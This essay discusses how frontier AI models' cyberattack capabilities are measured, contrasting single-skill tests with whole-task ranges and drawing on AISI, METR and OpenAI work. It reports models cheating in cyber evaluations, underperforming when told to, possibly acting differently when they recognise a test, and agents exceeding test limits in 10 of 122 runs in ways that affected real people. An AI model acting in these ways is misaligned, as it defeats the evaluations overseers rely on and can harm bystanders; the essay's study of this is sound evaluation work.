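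Results also depend on the choice of measure. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of The Last Ones into 9 milestones and gives credit for each one reached. A model that always stopped just before the end would score well on milestones but zero on complete attacks.

Models can also earn points without using the skill being tested. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability, which could make scores too high. Scores can also be too low, because models can sometimes underperform when told to, though AISI's 2025 review found no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

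These problems, along with tests that have become too easy, make current models difficult to assess. At METR, a non-profit that estimates how long a task AI can complete, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How far the parallel with nuclear winter goes

AI testers have a great advantage in being able to repeat their tests. Finding a successful attack on Zero Energy cost a median of about $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so AISI could run the test a dozen times, or change one condition and run it again. Climate scientists could quickly settle how much soot reaches the stratosphere if they could repeat tests on burning cities in the same way.

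But even the ranges are only partial end-to-end tests. Zero Energy had no security team to notice an intruder, no real users and no cloud systems, and a mistake in its setup gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally restrict help with hacking. The lack of defenders makes the result look more alarming than it would if the models had attacked a real target. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because solving one range doesn't show the limit of what a model can do.

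More realistic whole-task tests are more informative, but they can also cause some of the harm they are meant to predict. In August, AISI reported that agents had acted beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the agents had internet access and that some of their actions affected real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access.

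AI models also change much faster than the properties of soot. A good measurement of how much light soot absorbs will still be correct in forty years, but a measurement of Mythos Preview's chance of finishing The Last Ones was out of date within weeks, when a newer version of the same model doubled it. Measuring soot doesn't change how much light it absorbs, whereas a model might behave differently if it recognises a test.

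Finally, people and other AI systems will respond to what an AI system does. Defenders will repair flaws, and criminals will copy methods that work. No range includes all of these responses, and it isn't obvious whether they would mostly increase the harm or reduce it. Famine researchers have much the same problem, because they can simulate a bad harvest far better than they can predict whether governments will ban food exports.

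### The case for splitting the danger

Component tests need few resources, give early warning, and show where defenders could intervene. They are also much safer than letting a model try to cause the whole harm. When the best models scored zero on complete attacks in the ranges, single-skill tests could still distinguish a model that was nearly capable from one that was far from capable.

Quantitative risk models need the steps as well. A simple one for cyberattacks might be

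expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Testing a model mainly informs estimates of the third factor, but AI can change several factors at once. If it raised each of the first three by 50%, the expected harm would be about 3.4 times as large. Falling costs alone could have a large effect. GPT-6 Astra's median cost per solution of Zero Energy was $429, and its successor could find about two and a half times as many solutions for the same money.

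The multiple-stage fallacy is a hazard for such models too. One improvement, such as better recovery from mistakes, can raise the success rate of many steps together, much as one fire can disable several pumps. AISI cautions that even its expert-level single-skill tasks test skills only in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps. A sound risk model would therefore include whole-task results where they exist and use the component scores mainly to explain them.

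OpenAI's rules already allow for both kinds of evidence. Under these rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity either by finding and exploiting serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack from beginning to end when given only a general goal. The first is closer to a component skill, while the second is a whole task. Accepting either is better than requiring both, because a model could be dangerous in either way.

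The argument from inability has held up less well. OpenAI said in its preliminary assessment of Astra that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it later placed both GPT-6.2 models at that level, as Thesis9 reports. Once a leading model passes nearly all the component tests, its developer can no longer base a safety case on a missing skill. The case then has to rest on safeguards, restricted access and the strength of outside defences, which need their own tests.

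AISI still plans to test capabilities separately. The setup error left it unclear how much the initial access had helped, so the next version of Zero Energy will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside. That will show whether the models are better at breaking in or at moving around once inside. The original runs could not show this, even though every Astra run that finished had succeeded.
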